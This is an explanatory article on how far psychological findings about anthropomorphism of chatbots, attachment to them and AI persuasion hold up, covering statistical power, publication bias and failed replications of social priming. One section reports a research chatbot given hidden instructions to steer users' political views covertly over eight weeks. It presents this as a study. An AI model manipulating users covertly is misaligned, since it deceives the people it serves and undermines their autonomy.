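# How trustworthy is the psychology behind claims about AI anthropomorphism, attachment and persuasion?

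## The claims, and how a psychological finding is tested

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or a mind, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and the weather. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are easier to anthropomorphize than most objects because they answer in ordinary language. More than a billion people now use them. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied for decades how people respond to machines that behave socially. In the last few years, much of that work has moved to chatbots and expanded to include how people become attached to them and how far chatbots can persuade people.

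AI safety researchers and regulators draw on psychological research into how people respond to chatbots. If users trust a chatbot because it seems human, grieve when a company switches it off, or change their vote after talking to it, developers may need to design against those effects. But since about 2011, researchers who repeated well-known psychology experiments have often failed to get the original result. Replication results were especially poor for social priming, the claim that incidental exposure to a cue (words about old age, say) changes later judgement or behaviour without the person noticing. How far the newer findings about AI can be trusted depends on exactly what researchers claim and how they tested it.

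### Three families of claims

One group of claims is that people attribute minds to AI systems and trust a system more when it seems more human. The claim about minds appears well supported. In work by Colombatto and Fleming, cited in the literature survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) also tested the link to trust, with 3,500 people across ten countries. In the first experiment, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food, and then rated it. About 75% rated it as conscious on a five-point scale. But when asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer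 than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of the replies.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a human name, a chatty tone, uneven reply speeds and a lot of warmth, and gave others a plain, factual one. Participants rated the first chatbot as more human-like but did not trust it more, at least for small talk about dinner. The researchers measured trust by how many points people handed to the chatbot in a game with real incentives, and the average difference between the most and least human-like versions was close to zero.

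A second family of claims concerns attachment, particularly emotional dependence, meaning distress at losing access to a chatbot or reliance on it for emotional needs. This claim has already reached policy. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, says attachment to AI companions has "spread like wildfire", and that he and his co-authors see evidence of "pathological" dependence in a subset of users.

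The best-known episode came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company brought the old model back. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed some kind of bond with the model, and people described crying or losing a safe haven. The posts are good evidence that such attachments exist but almost none of how common they are, since they came from only 381 accounts and users who didn't mind the change had no reason to post.

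The third family of claims is that AI can persuade people, changing what they believe and what they choose to do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had UK adults talk for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, these people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures (the correlation across 15 conditions was 0.05), so a study of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

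### Real, large, general, important

The claim that "AI persuades people" raises four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the effect is real or came from chance or a flaw in the method, how large it is, whether it holds outside the study, and whether it matters for safety. A favorable answer to one doesn't settle the others.

Measured effects of AI persuasion can differ widely, even within one field experiment. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal version for the same period, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic. The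 open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average), while the eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034.

Both effects may well be real, though the stealth effect only just passes the statistical test and its margin of error reaches down to zero. The open conversation's effect is ten times as large. On a simple for-or-against question, the open conversation shifted 21 people in a hundred and the stealth campaign shifted about one, which could easily be noise. Outside the study, the larger effect depends on a persuasive conversation taking place at all. Even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers were paying them to chat at least ten times a week.

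An experiment alone can't establish whether a finding matters for safety. That also depends on how many people the effect could reach, whether it would be detected, and how much harm it could do, and most psychological studies measure none of these. A one-point shift might decide a close election if a company could produce it across a whole country without getting caught, while a 21-point shift among people who have agreed to be argued with might change very little.

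### P-values, effect size and power

Researchers mostly use the p-value to judge whether an effect is real. Suppose an experimenter compares two groups and finds a difference. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. The probability that the finding is false is a different quantity, and when p = 0.04 it can be far higher than 4%, as the arithmetic below will show. A significant result isn't necessarily important either, because with enough participants even a tiny difference will produce a small p-value.

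Effect size measures how large an effect is, which is usually what people care about. One measure, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.3 is a difference of 6 points. That is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time. Other studies report r, a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, and an r of 0.25 to a d of about 0.5.

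Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Many of the problems in this literature come from low power.

Imagine an experimenter who gives ten people a warm chatbot with a human name and ten other people a plain one, and then compares how much each group trusts it. Suppose the warm version really does raise trust, with a true d of 0.3. With groups this small, the luck of who lands in which group makes the observed d bounce around a lot. Its standard error, the typical size of that bounce, is about √(2/10), or 0.45. To get p below 0.05 in the usual two-sided test, the observed difference has to reach about 2.1 standard errors:

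d > 2.1 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.94

The true effect is 0.3, but an estimate must be more than three times that size to be statistically significant. This happens only about 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the study finds no significant effect, even though the effect exists. Every significant estimate therefore exaggerates the size of the effect at least threefold, and a few also point in the wrong direction.

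The experimenter would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At that size, the smallest d that counts as significant drops to about 0.21, which is below the true value, so a result no longer has to exaggerate the effect to be significant.

Ten per group is a realistic sample size, at least for the older research on robots that many claims about human-like AI rely on. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, reviewed recent meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) of how people interact with robots. In four of them, the median study had between 21 and 37 participants in total. Some of those studies tested each person under both conditions, which makes a small sample more informative, but Leichtmann and his co-authors still concluded that many were too small for the modest effects the field should expect. They call the resulting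 inflation of effects the "winner's curse", as statisticians do.

### How exaggerated results fill a literature

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. A study that overestimates an effect by chance does little harm if all the null results are published alongside it, but they usually aren't, so the research record as a whole becomes distorted.

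If a hundred laboratories run the ten-per-group experiment on a real effect (d = 0.3), about 10 will reach significance. If another hundred run it on an effect that doesn't exist, about 5 will, because a threshold of 0.05 lets through one null effect in twenty. If journals print only these 15 results, a third of the printed findings are false, though every one has p below 0.05. Readers can't tell the true findings from the false ones by effect size, since all 15 show a d of at least 0.94 in one direction or the other. Pooling them in a meta-analysis would still give too high an estimate, because the studies that would have lowered the average weren't published. With 175 people per group, there would be about 80 true findings and 5 false ones.

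Flexible analysis makes this worse. A study of chatbots and trust might record self-reported trust, points given in a game, willingness to follow advice, plans to use the chatbot again and ratings of it as a friend. If none of these really changes, and the five tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A researcher who reports only that result can publish an effect that isn't real. Methodologists call this p-hacking. A related practice is HARKing, "hypothesising after the results are known", in which the researcher presents an unexpected result as if it had been predicted. Leichtmann and his co-authors give the example of an effect that appears only in men over 52 living in Upper Austria.

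None of this requires bad faith. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five independent analysts test each claim on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size (Cohen's d), though 74% reached the same overall conclusion and 2% found the opposite. Rerunning the original analysis can also give different numbers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and found that data were available for only 24%. They could check 143 papers, and reproduced the published numbers exactly for about 54% of them.

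### Deciding in advance

Preregistration is the standard remedy for flexible analysis. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect or see the data, so that anyone can later compare the plan with the paper. In a typical case, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers registered all four experiments on a public site before collecting data, marked which analyses they had planned, and listed their departures from the plan in an appendix. Departures are common and often sensible, and preregistration lets readers see them. In the basic income experiment, for instance, Velez and colleagues label the vote-shift figures as an analysis they thought of afterwards, so a careful reader will rely on those figures a little less.

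Preregistration has limits. A vague plan still leaves researchers many choices after they see the data, and preregistering a study with ten people per group doesn't make the sample any larger. Journals can also still reject a null result. Registered Reports address that last problem. Researchers submit their plan for peer review, and the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the results, so a finding of no effect is published on the same terms as a striking one.

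### Doing it again

A replication tests a published claim with new evidence. A close replication keeps as much of the original method as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. For the trust experiment described earlier, a close replication would reuse the chatbot instructions and the points game. A conceptual replication might give people a voice assistant and see whether they follow its medical advice.

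Close and conceptual replications are both useful, but close ones are better at exposing a false finding. When a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the original can always blame the new method, and when it succeeds they count it as support, so a weak idea can keep gaining support without any result counting against it. A close replication leaves less room for that, but it still leaves some, because no one can repeat a study exactly. If an American experiment from 2009 used President Obama as its example of a sitting president, a team repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president. The right choice depends on whether the theory was about Obama himself or about sitting presidents.

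The best recent estimate of how often published findings replicate comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). For its replication arm, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The teams used original materials where they could, put their designs through peer review and preregistered them. The median sample was 545 people in the replications, compared with 206 in the original studies.

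Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. About 40% showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect size fell from an r of 0.25 to 0.10. In psychology alone, 49.0% of 58 papers replicated, and the median r fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

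Some of that decline was inevitable, because the project retested only positive results, and results selected for being positive are more likely to overestimate an effect by chance than to underestimate it. The papers also predate today's chatbots, and the teams could attempt only the replications that were feasible. Still, the figure is a useful starting point. An ordinary, unreplicated psychology finding from those years has about an even chance of replicating, and the true effect is probably a good deal smaller than the published one. A preregistered experiment with thousands of participants should have better odds, though SCORE doesn't show how much better.

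The 49.3% also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. This spread is less alarming than it looks, because the same replication can succeed by one measure and fail by another. An imaginary paper exactly at the medians would have an r of 0.25 in 206 people in the original study and 0.10 in 545 people in the replication. The replication would be significant in the right direction (p is about 0.02), so it would succeed by the usual measure. It would also succeed if judged by the combined effect of the two studies, which is significant too. But the 95% confidence interval around the replication, roughly the range of effects that fit its data, would run from about 0.02 to 0.18. The original 0.25 lies outside that interval, so the replication would fail by that measure.

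These measures test different things. Pooling tests whether all the evidence together points to an effect. It gave the highest rate, 74.8%, partly because every original result was positive and so counted towards its own confirmation. The confidence-interval check tests whether the original estimate was about the right size. It gave the lowest rate, and it is harsh because it treats the original estimate as if it had no error and counts a replication as a failure if the effect is much bigger, as well as much smaller. Someone who only wants to know whether chatbots can shift opinions at all might reasonably prefer a lenient measure, but a regulator who has to weigh the size of a risk against the burden of a rule needs a stricter one.

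A single failed replication does not show that the original finding was false. The replication may have had too little power to detect the true effect. The SCORE replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the effects as originally published, but if the true effect is an r of 0.10, a study of 545 people will miss it about one time in three. The risk is greater for a replicator who trusts an inflated estimate, such as the d of 0.94 from the ten-per-group example. They will calculate that about 19 people per group are enough, and will then have roughly a one in seven chance of detecting the true d of 0.3. The new team may also have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on something that differed between the studies, such as the country or the decade.

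That last possibility is legitimate but very easy to abuse. Leichtmann and his co-authors point out that after any failed replication, a defender can list almost endless differences that might explain it, and a hypothesis defended this way can never be shown to be false. The solution is to name the condition that supposedly matters and test it in a new, large study. If several close replications with adequate power all produce effects near zero, such explanations become less plausible.

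A successful replication also needs some caution, because two studies can share the same flaw. If another team used the same consciousness scale as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, it might well find again that about three-quarters of people rate a chatbot as conscious. The finding would have replicated, but it would still be unclear whether those people believe the chatbot is conscious or just chose an answer they would never have thought of themselves.

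## What failed replications of social priming and embodiment showed

Social priming findings have replicated much less often than psychology findings in general, about half of which replicated in SCORE. This matters for judging research on AI because many claims about chatbots and robots also involve a small cue, such as a human name or a friendly tone, that supposedly changes how people behave towards a machine without their noticing.

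### The walking study

In the best-known experiment, from *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996), students at New York University were given 30 sets of five jumbled words and asked to make a four-word sentence from each. Some students' sets included words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "grey", but none about slowness. The other students got neutral words. As each student left, an accomplice with a hidden stopwatch timed how long they took to walk 9.75 metres down the corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. The same researchers repeated the study with 30 new students and got almost the same result (8.20 and 7.23 seconds).

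These effects are very large, with a d of 1.04 in the first study and 0.79 in the second, but they come from only 15 people per group. With groups that small, d has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the second result was barely significant. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a critical blog post from 2026, puts the chance of two significant results in a row at about 4% even if the true d were 0.42.

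Bargh and his co-authors based their explanation on the nineteenth-century psychologist William James's idea that merely thinking about an action makes a person more likely to do it. They argued that people use the same mental representations to perceive a kind of behaviour and to carry it out. In their account, the words activate the stereotype of old people, which includes slowness, and the idea of slowness makes the student walk slowly. The student doesn't have to intend this or be aware of it. When the researchers questioned 19 other students who had done the word task, only one had noticed a connection with old age.

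Doyen, Klein and colleagues (*Behavioral Priming*, 2012) repeated the study in Brussels with 120 students and timed them with infrared sensors. They surveyed 80 people to find suitable French words for old age, and sealed the tasks in envelopes so that the experimenters wouldn't know which version a student had. Students given the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

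Doyen and his colleagues then tested whether the experimenters could produce the effect. They told five new experimenters that the old-age words would make students walk more slowly, and told five others that the words would make them walk faster. Each experimenter's first "student" was an accomplice who walked as that experimenter had been told to expect. This time the experimenters could tell which version each student had.

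Students given the old-age words again walked more slowly than the others, but only when the experimenters expected them to. The sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for these students and 6.52 for the others. When experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors recorded almost no difference (6.07 and 6.01 seconds). Those same experimenters also used stopwatches, and their expectations biased their timing, so the students given the old-age words appeared to be more than half a second faster.

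The evidence doesn't show that expectations also produced the 1996 result. Doyen and his colleagues wrote that the original article reported no precautions to keep the experimenter who gave out the task unaware of the condition, but Bargh and his co-authors did report some. The experimenter packed the tasks beforehand and picked one at random. The second Brussels experiment was also small, with 50 students spread over four conditions and only five experimenters for each expectation, so it needed replicating as much as the original did.

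The idea that experimenters' beliefs can produce priming effects has since had some support. Gilder and Heerey (2018), in *The role of experimenter belief in social priming*, separately varied which prime participants received and which prime the experimenter believed they had received. Across four experiments, the experimenter's belief changed participants' behaviour and the prime did not. They also point out that most priming researchers don't explicitly report double-blind procedures, in which neither the participant nor the experimenter knows the condition.

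### Why semantic priming survives

These failed replications don't cast doubt on semantic priming, the finding that people usually recognise a word such as "doctor" faster just after reading a related word such as "nurse" than after an unrelated one such as "cat". The standard explanation is that related concepts are linked in memory, so activating one partly activates the others. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025), a Registered Report with 25,163 participants and 19 languages, found the effect again.

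The first step in Bargh's proposed mechanism is therefore plausible. Words about old age probably do bring old age to mind, since students in Brussels who had read them picked a picture of an old person more often than chance would predict. But the idea of old age then has to activate the idea of slowness, which has to affect how the student walks, and the effect has to last until the student is in the corridor. Effects usually weaken along a chain like this. Suppose the words could affect walking speed only through three links, each with a correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable in psychology. The correlation between the words and walking speed would then be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, and an experimenter would need more than 5,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

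A more direct form of priming, from hostile words to judgements of hostility, had a small effect on one of two measures when it was retested. In 1979, Srull and Wyer reported that people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences then rated a man called Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguous, about 3 points more hostile on an 11-point scale. That experiment had 96 participants spread over 24 conditions, and the published statistics may contain an error. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) repeated the central comparison in 22 laboratories with 5,610 people, using a protocol that Wyer had vetted. The difference was 0.08 points, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. It was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, so by the usual standard the finding replicated, but at roughly a fortieth of its original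 size. On the study's other measure, ratings of individual acts, the difference was 0.08 points in the opposite direction.

Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, argue that nobody has properly defined social priming, and that critics leave out well-replicated work on prejudice and attitudes that also uses social primes. In their view, reliable and unreliable priming effects differ mainly in study design. The reliable studies mostly test each person under every condition, often over hundreds of trials, so each person's responses are compared with their own. The unreliable ones compare separate groups and often take one measurement per person. With 15 people per group, a study like the walking experiment would have good power only if the true d were about 1.06 or larger.

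Sherman and Rivers are probably right that design matters more than social content. Their argument explains why the original studies were weak evidence, but not why much larger studies with the same design keep finding no effect.

### Seventy close replications

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected the 70 close replications they could find, which covered 49 published findings. The replications involved 30,372 people and the original studies 3,087. The original authors had interpreted all 49 effects as significant, although several p-values fell just above 0.05 when Mac Giolla and his colleagues recalculated them.

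Of the 70 replications, 12 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction, and 66 found a smaller effect than the original. The average effect size (d) was 0.72 in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications. The 0.14 average is misleading because the results depended almost entirely on who ran the replication.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Pooled d | 95% confidence interval |
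|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

No successes in 52 attempts is what one might expect if the effects don't exist. Each test of a null effect has a 2.5% chance of coming out significant in the predicted direction, so the chance of getting none in 52 is about 27%. If the true effect size were d = 0.37, a replication with 65 people per group (about the typical size here) would succeed a little more than half the time, so 52 replications should produce more than 25 successes.

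If the original authors did so much better because of a skill that others lacked, that skill would have to be very rare, since more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. The successful replications had a median of only 60 participants, and just one of the 12 was preregistered. Original authors may have had more freedom in their analysis, or less reason to publish a failure of their own work. They may also have carried over a flaw from the first study, such as an experimenter who knew which condition each participant was in. The review can't separate these explanations, but each is a reason to want replications by an independent team.

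The main weakness is that replicators may have picked results they already doubted, so the 35 findings that independent teams tested aren't a random sample of the field. Mac Giolla and his colleagues accept this. They conclude that the burden of proof now lies with people who believe in social priming, not that every such effect is false.

### A meta-analysis with the opposite conclusion

A year earlier, in *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) pooled 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average d of 0.37. They concluded that priming is real and robust, even after correcting for publication bias.

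The two reviews disagree partly because they pooled different kinds of studies. Dai and his colleagues included original studies and conceptual replications, with primes ranging from religious words to pictures of money. Only three of their 224 reports mentioned preregistration, so most of the studies were open to selective reporting. Mac Giolla's team included only attempts to repeat a particular published result, and their publication depended less on whether they succeeded.

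An average can also hide a lot of variation. Dai and his colleagues' variance estimates imply that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.15. Replication Index's *Priming*, a 2026 critique of the meta-analysis, similarly argues that a positive average over hundreds of different procedures doesn't identify one that works reliably.

The average also doesn't test the most striking claim, that cues affect people without their noticing the influence. About 84% of the effects came from primes that participants could consciously see, and only about 38% came from studies that used careful step-by-step questioning to check what participants had noticed. Some of these effects may be ordinary responses to an obvious hint, and others may come from demand characteristics, the features of a study that let participants guess what the researcher expects and answer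 accordingly.

### How bias correction works, and how it fails

Dai and his colleagues knew that publication bias could inflate their average and tried several ways of removing it. Most of these methods exploit the fact that, when journals favour significant results, the small studies in print tend to show larger effects than the big ones. A method called PET fits a straight line to this pattern:

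observed effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

A larger study has a smaller standard error, so b₀ is the effect the line predicts for an infinitely large study. In the priming data, b₀ was 0.15 and b₁ was 0.99. A study with 15 people per group has a standard error of about 0.37, so the line predicts a d of about 0.51. With 500 per group, the prediction falls to about 0.21. PET tends to correct too much when a real effect exists, so analysts who find a b₀ above zero usually switch to PEESE, a related method that replaces the standard error with its square. For the priming data, the PEESE estimate was a d of 0.29.

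In a selection model, the analyst instead assumes that certain results are less likely to be published, and gives more weight to the published results of that kind to make up for the missing ones. The corrected effect depends heavily on this assumption. With the same data, it was 0.27 if journals strongly favoured significant results in either direction, and 0.03 if they strongly favoured only significant positive results.

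Dai and his colleagues preferred the first assumption because their data included negative effects. That's reasonable but not decisive, because a bias towards positive results would make negative ones rarer without removing them all. But the 0.03 depends on how severe a bias the analysts chose to assume, so it isn't a measurement of the true effect either. Dai and his colleagues put more trust in another method, which accounts for several effects coming from the same study. With that method, the estimate stayed at 0.14 even if significant results were 10,000 times more likely to be published, and they report that it also remained significant under a severe bias towards positive results.

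These corrections are designed to deal with missing studies, but p-hacking changes the results of studies that do get published, so corrected estimates can still be too high. They can also be too low. If researchers with a powerful manipulation tend to recruit fewer people, small studies will have larger effects even without bias, and PET will remove some of a real effect. PET is also less accurate when true effects vary a great deal, as they seem to here.

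The 13 preregistered effects in the meta-analysis averaged 0.02. Dai and his colleagues call this too little evidence to settle anything, and on its own it is, because the confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24. They also suggest that journals may now favour failed replications, and that replicators can make choices that cause a study to fail. Both could happen, but an earlier meta-analysis of money priming, by Lodder and colleagues, also found almost no effect in preregistered studies (0.01), and Mac Giolla's 52 independent replications give a far narrower interval around zero. Close replications of a particular priming procedure are much better evidence of whether it works than a corrected average of studies that mostly used other procedures.

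### Could hidden conditions explain the failures?

Defenders of priming often say that the effects are subtle and depend on context, so each failed replication may have differed from the original in some way that mattered (a "hidden moderator"). Bargh suggested several for the Brussels study. According to Replication Index, he argued that too many old-age words might have made the students aware of the theme, that the instructions might have drawn attention to walking, and that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. These are all possible, but the Brussels team reportedly ran another study to address his concerns, and it also failed, though it was never published in a journal.

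The general argument that priming depends on context can be tested. If it were right, some independent teams should have happened on the right conditions, and results should have varied between teams by more than chance. Mac Giolla and colleagues found almost no variation among the 52 independent replications beyond what sampling error would produce. The argument could still be right if all those teams missed the necessary conditions, for instance because the effects occurred only in an earlier decade, but then the effects would be of little use for predicting what people do now. The McCarthy study also weakens this defence, because one of the original authors had approved the procedure in advance.

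Hidden moderators also helped to conceal early failures. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age and neutral primes in two studies and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Their main finding became that participants asked to think about a particular old person, Princess Juliana of the Netherlands, walked faster. Other teams reported that priming worked only in certain people, such as those high in self-consciousness. Replication Index argues that researchers then counted these papers as support for priming although the basic comparison had failed. Not every early study failed, and one in 2011 reported a d of 0.70 for walking speed, but counting "successful" papers would have made the evidence look far too favourable.

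### Warm coffee and warm hands

An embodiment effect is a change in social judgement caused by a bodily sensation. Bargh, Williams and colleagues claim in *From the physical to the psychological* that feeling warmth, distance, hardness or roughness activates the related abstract idea, which influences how people judge and treat others without their awareness. For example, holding a warm cup should make a stranger seem to have a warmer personality.

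In 2008, Williams and Bargh reported two experiments on whether physical warmth changes how people judge and treat others. In one, 41 people briefly held hot or iced coffee and then judged another person's character. In the other, 53 people handled a hot or cold therapeutic pad and then chose a reward for themselves or for a friend. Heat appeared to make people judge more kindly and choose more generously, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.31.

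In *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, Chabris and colleagues repeated both studies outside the laboratory, with 128 and 177 people and double-blind procedures. The correlations were −0.03 and 0.02. With samples of that size, the confidence intervals reach up to only about 0.14 and 0.17, so these results would be hard to reconcile with the original effects, though they can't exclude much smaller ones. In *Replication of "Experiencing physical warmth promotes interpersonal warmth" by Williams & Bargh*, Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2014) had already repeated the heat-pad study in three laboratories with 861 people. They found no effect in any laboratory or in the combined data.

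Williams had helped with the preregistration and shared his data, and he agreed that the replication was competent. But in *Improving Psychological Science Requires Theory, Data, and Caution*, he still defended the idea, citing conceptual replications. In one, securely attached children gave away more stickers in a warm room than in a cold one, while insecurely attached children did not. Another found that physical and social warmth activated similar areas of the brain.

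Corker, Lynott and their co-authors answered that the relevant studies had an average of 38 participants, when about 176 would be needed to detect a typical effect in social psychology. They also pointed out that strong theoretical backing is no reason to take a failed replication less seriously. If the theory clearly predicts that a hot pad makes people more generous, a failure to find this in a large sample counts against the theory. They accepted that their summary had been too sweeping, since their results concerned hot and cold packs and not every possible link between temperature and kindness.

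Other embodiment claims have held up better, at least in part. The facial feedback hypothesis holds that a person's expression affects their mood, so that smiling makes them a little happier. In a 1988 experiment, Strack, Martin and Stepper had people hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. These people found cartoons funnier. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2016) repeated this in 17 laboratories and found almost no difference. Coles and colleagues (2022) brought supporters and sceptics together to design a larger test with 3,878 people in 19 countries. Copying a smile from a photograph, or following instructions to move the face into one, increased happiness. The evidence for the pen task was less conclusive.

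This record is better than the coffee study's, but it supports a more modest claim, that a person's facial expression can directly affect their own mood. The effect was clearest when people could easily tell that they were smiling, which makes it harder to rule out that some of them guessed the study's purpose and answered accordingly.

Robotics researchers took up the warmth idea before these replications appeared. In *Can You Hold My Hand?*, Nie and colleagues (2012) assigned 39 people to hold a warm robot hand, a cold one or none, and reported that warmth increased feelings of friendship and trust. Park and Lee (2014) found that the skin temperature of a robot dinosaur affected how people rated it. But Willemse, Heylen and van Erp (2018) found that communicating through a warm touch device did not make people feel socially closer.

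With about 13 people per group, a difference between two groups in the robot-hand study would be statistically significant only if the observed d was around 0.8 or more. Even if the result is real, it might not be an embodiment effect, because people may simply dislike holding a cold mechanical hand and rate the robot lower for it. That would still be useful to a robot designer, but it wouldn't show that warmth unconsciously activates the idea of friendship. To support that claim, researchers would need a large, preregistered comparison that separated comfort from social judgement and hid the purpose from participants.

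### Warning signs to look for in AI studies

No item on this list proves that a finding is false, but a study with several of them needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

- The groups are small and the effect is large but only just significant, as in the second walking study.
- Only the original authors, or people working with them, have obtained the result.
- The supporting studies all use different methods, and nobody has closely repeated the first one.
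- The effect shrinks towards zero in larger or preregistered studies.
- The people running the sessions or scoring the conversations know which version of the chatbot each participant used.
- Participants could easily guess the purpose, for instance because they rate a chatbot's "warmth" just after reading that it is caring.
- The claim runs through several steps, from a cue to a feeling to a later action, but the researchers measured only the beginning and the end.
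- The main comparison failed, and the paper's headline is an effect in one subgroup that the researchers hadn't predicted.
- A meta-analysis gives an average without the range of effects to expect in a new study, or reports only one way of correcting for publication bias.

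## Theories of why people treat machines as people, and direct tests of them

Researchers usually use one of two theories to explain why people treat machines as people. The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism concerns when people see a mind in something that isn't human, and predicts that this varies a lot from person to person. Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) concerns behaviour. In its original form, it predicts that everyone automatically applies social rules such as politeness to computers, even people who know that computers have no feelings. A key study behind each theory had only about 20 participants, and other researchers have since repeated both studies with larger samples.

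### The three-factor theory

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that whether people anthropomorphize something depends on what knowledge comes to mind, how much they want to understand it, and how much they want company.

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they tend to use that knowledge to make sense of other things, especially things that look or sound human. A Chicago Booth article on Epley's research gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that bring a human to mind. Chatbots have no eyes, but they write fluent sentences, which only people could do until a few years ago. If this theory is right, almost everyone should anthropomorphize a chatbot a little, and more if it speaks aloud or has a name. Someone who knows how a language model works should do it less, since they have another way to explain its answers.

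The wish to understand and predict, which Epley and his co-authors call effectance motivation, can lead people to treat machines as people because intentions are an easy way to explain erratic behaviour. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday should therefore seem to have more of a mind than one that responds consistently. Chicago Booth also reports an experiment in which thinking about objects activated the parts of the brain that people use to work out what others are thinking. Epley takes this as a sign that talk of a gadget's "mind" may be more than a metaphor, but the same brain area can be involved in several kinds of thinking, so the overlap is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

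The prediction that matters most for companion chatbots comes from sociality motivation, the need for company. People who lack human contact should be more inclined to see human qualities in nonhuman things, so a lonely user should attribute more of a mind to a chatbot than a less lonely user of the same chatbot. If so, the users with the fewest friends to talk to are also the most likely to mistake a chatbot for someone who cares about them.

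### Do lonely people see more minds?

Three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) supported the loneliness prediction. In the first, chronically lonely people attributed more human traits to gadgets. In the other two, the researchers made some participants feel lonely, then measured their belief in supernatural beings and how they described pets. The third study suggested that loneliness, rather than unpleasant feelings in general, was responsible for the effect.

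The first study appears to have had only 20 participants. That figure comes from John Protzko, a psychologist who reviewed the plan for a later replication, in comments published with Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?*. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of that size would detect it only about 13% of the time, and the correlation it found in those cases would be more than twice the true one.

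The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies, tested whether making people feel lonely increases their belief in supernatural beings and found no clear effect in 78 people. If the two groups were equal in size, the test had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5), so the result is weak evidence against the effect.

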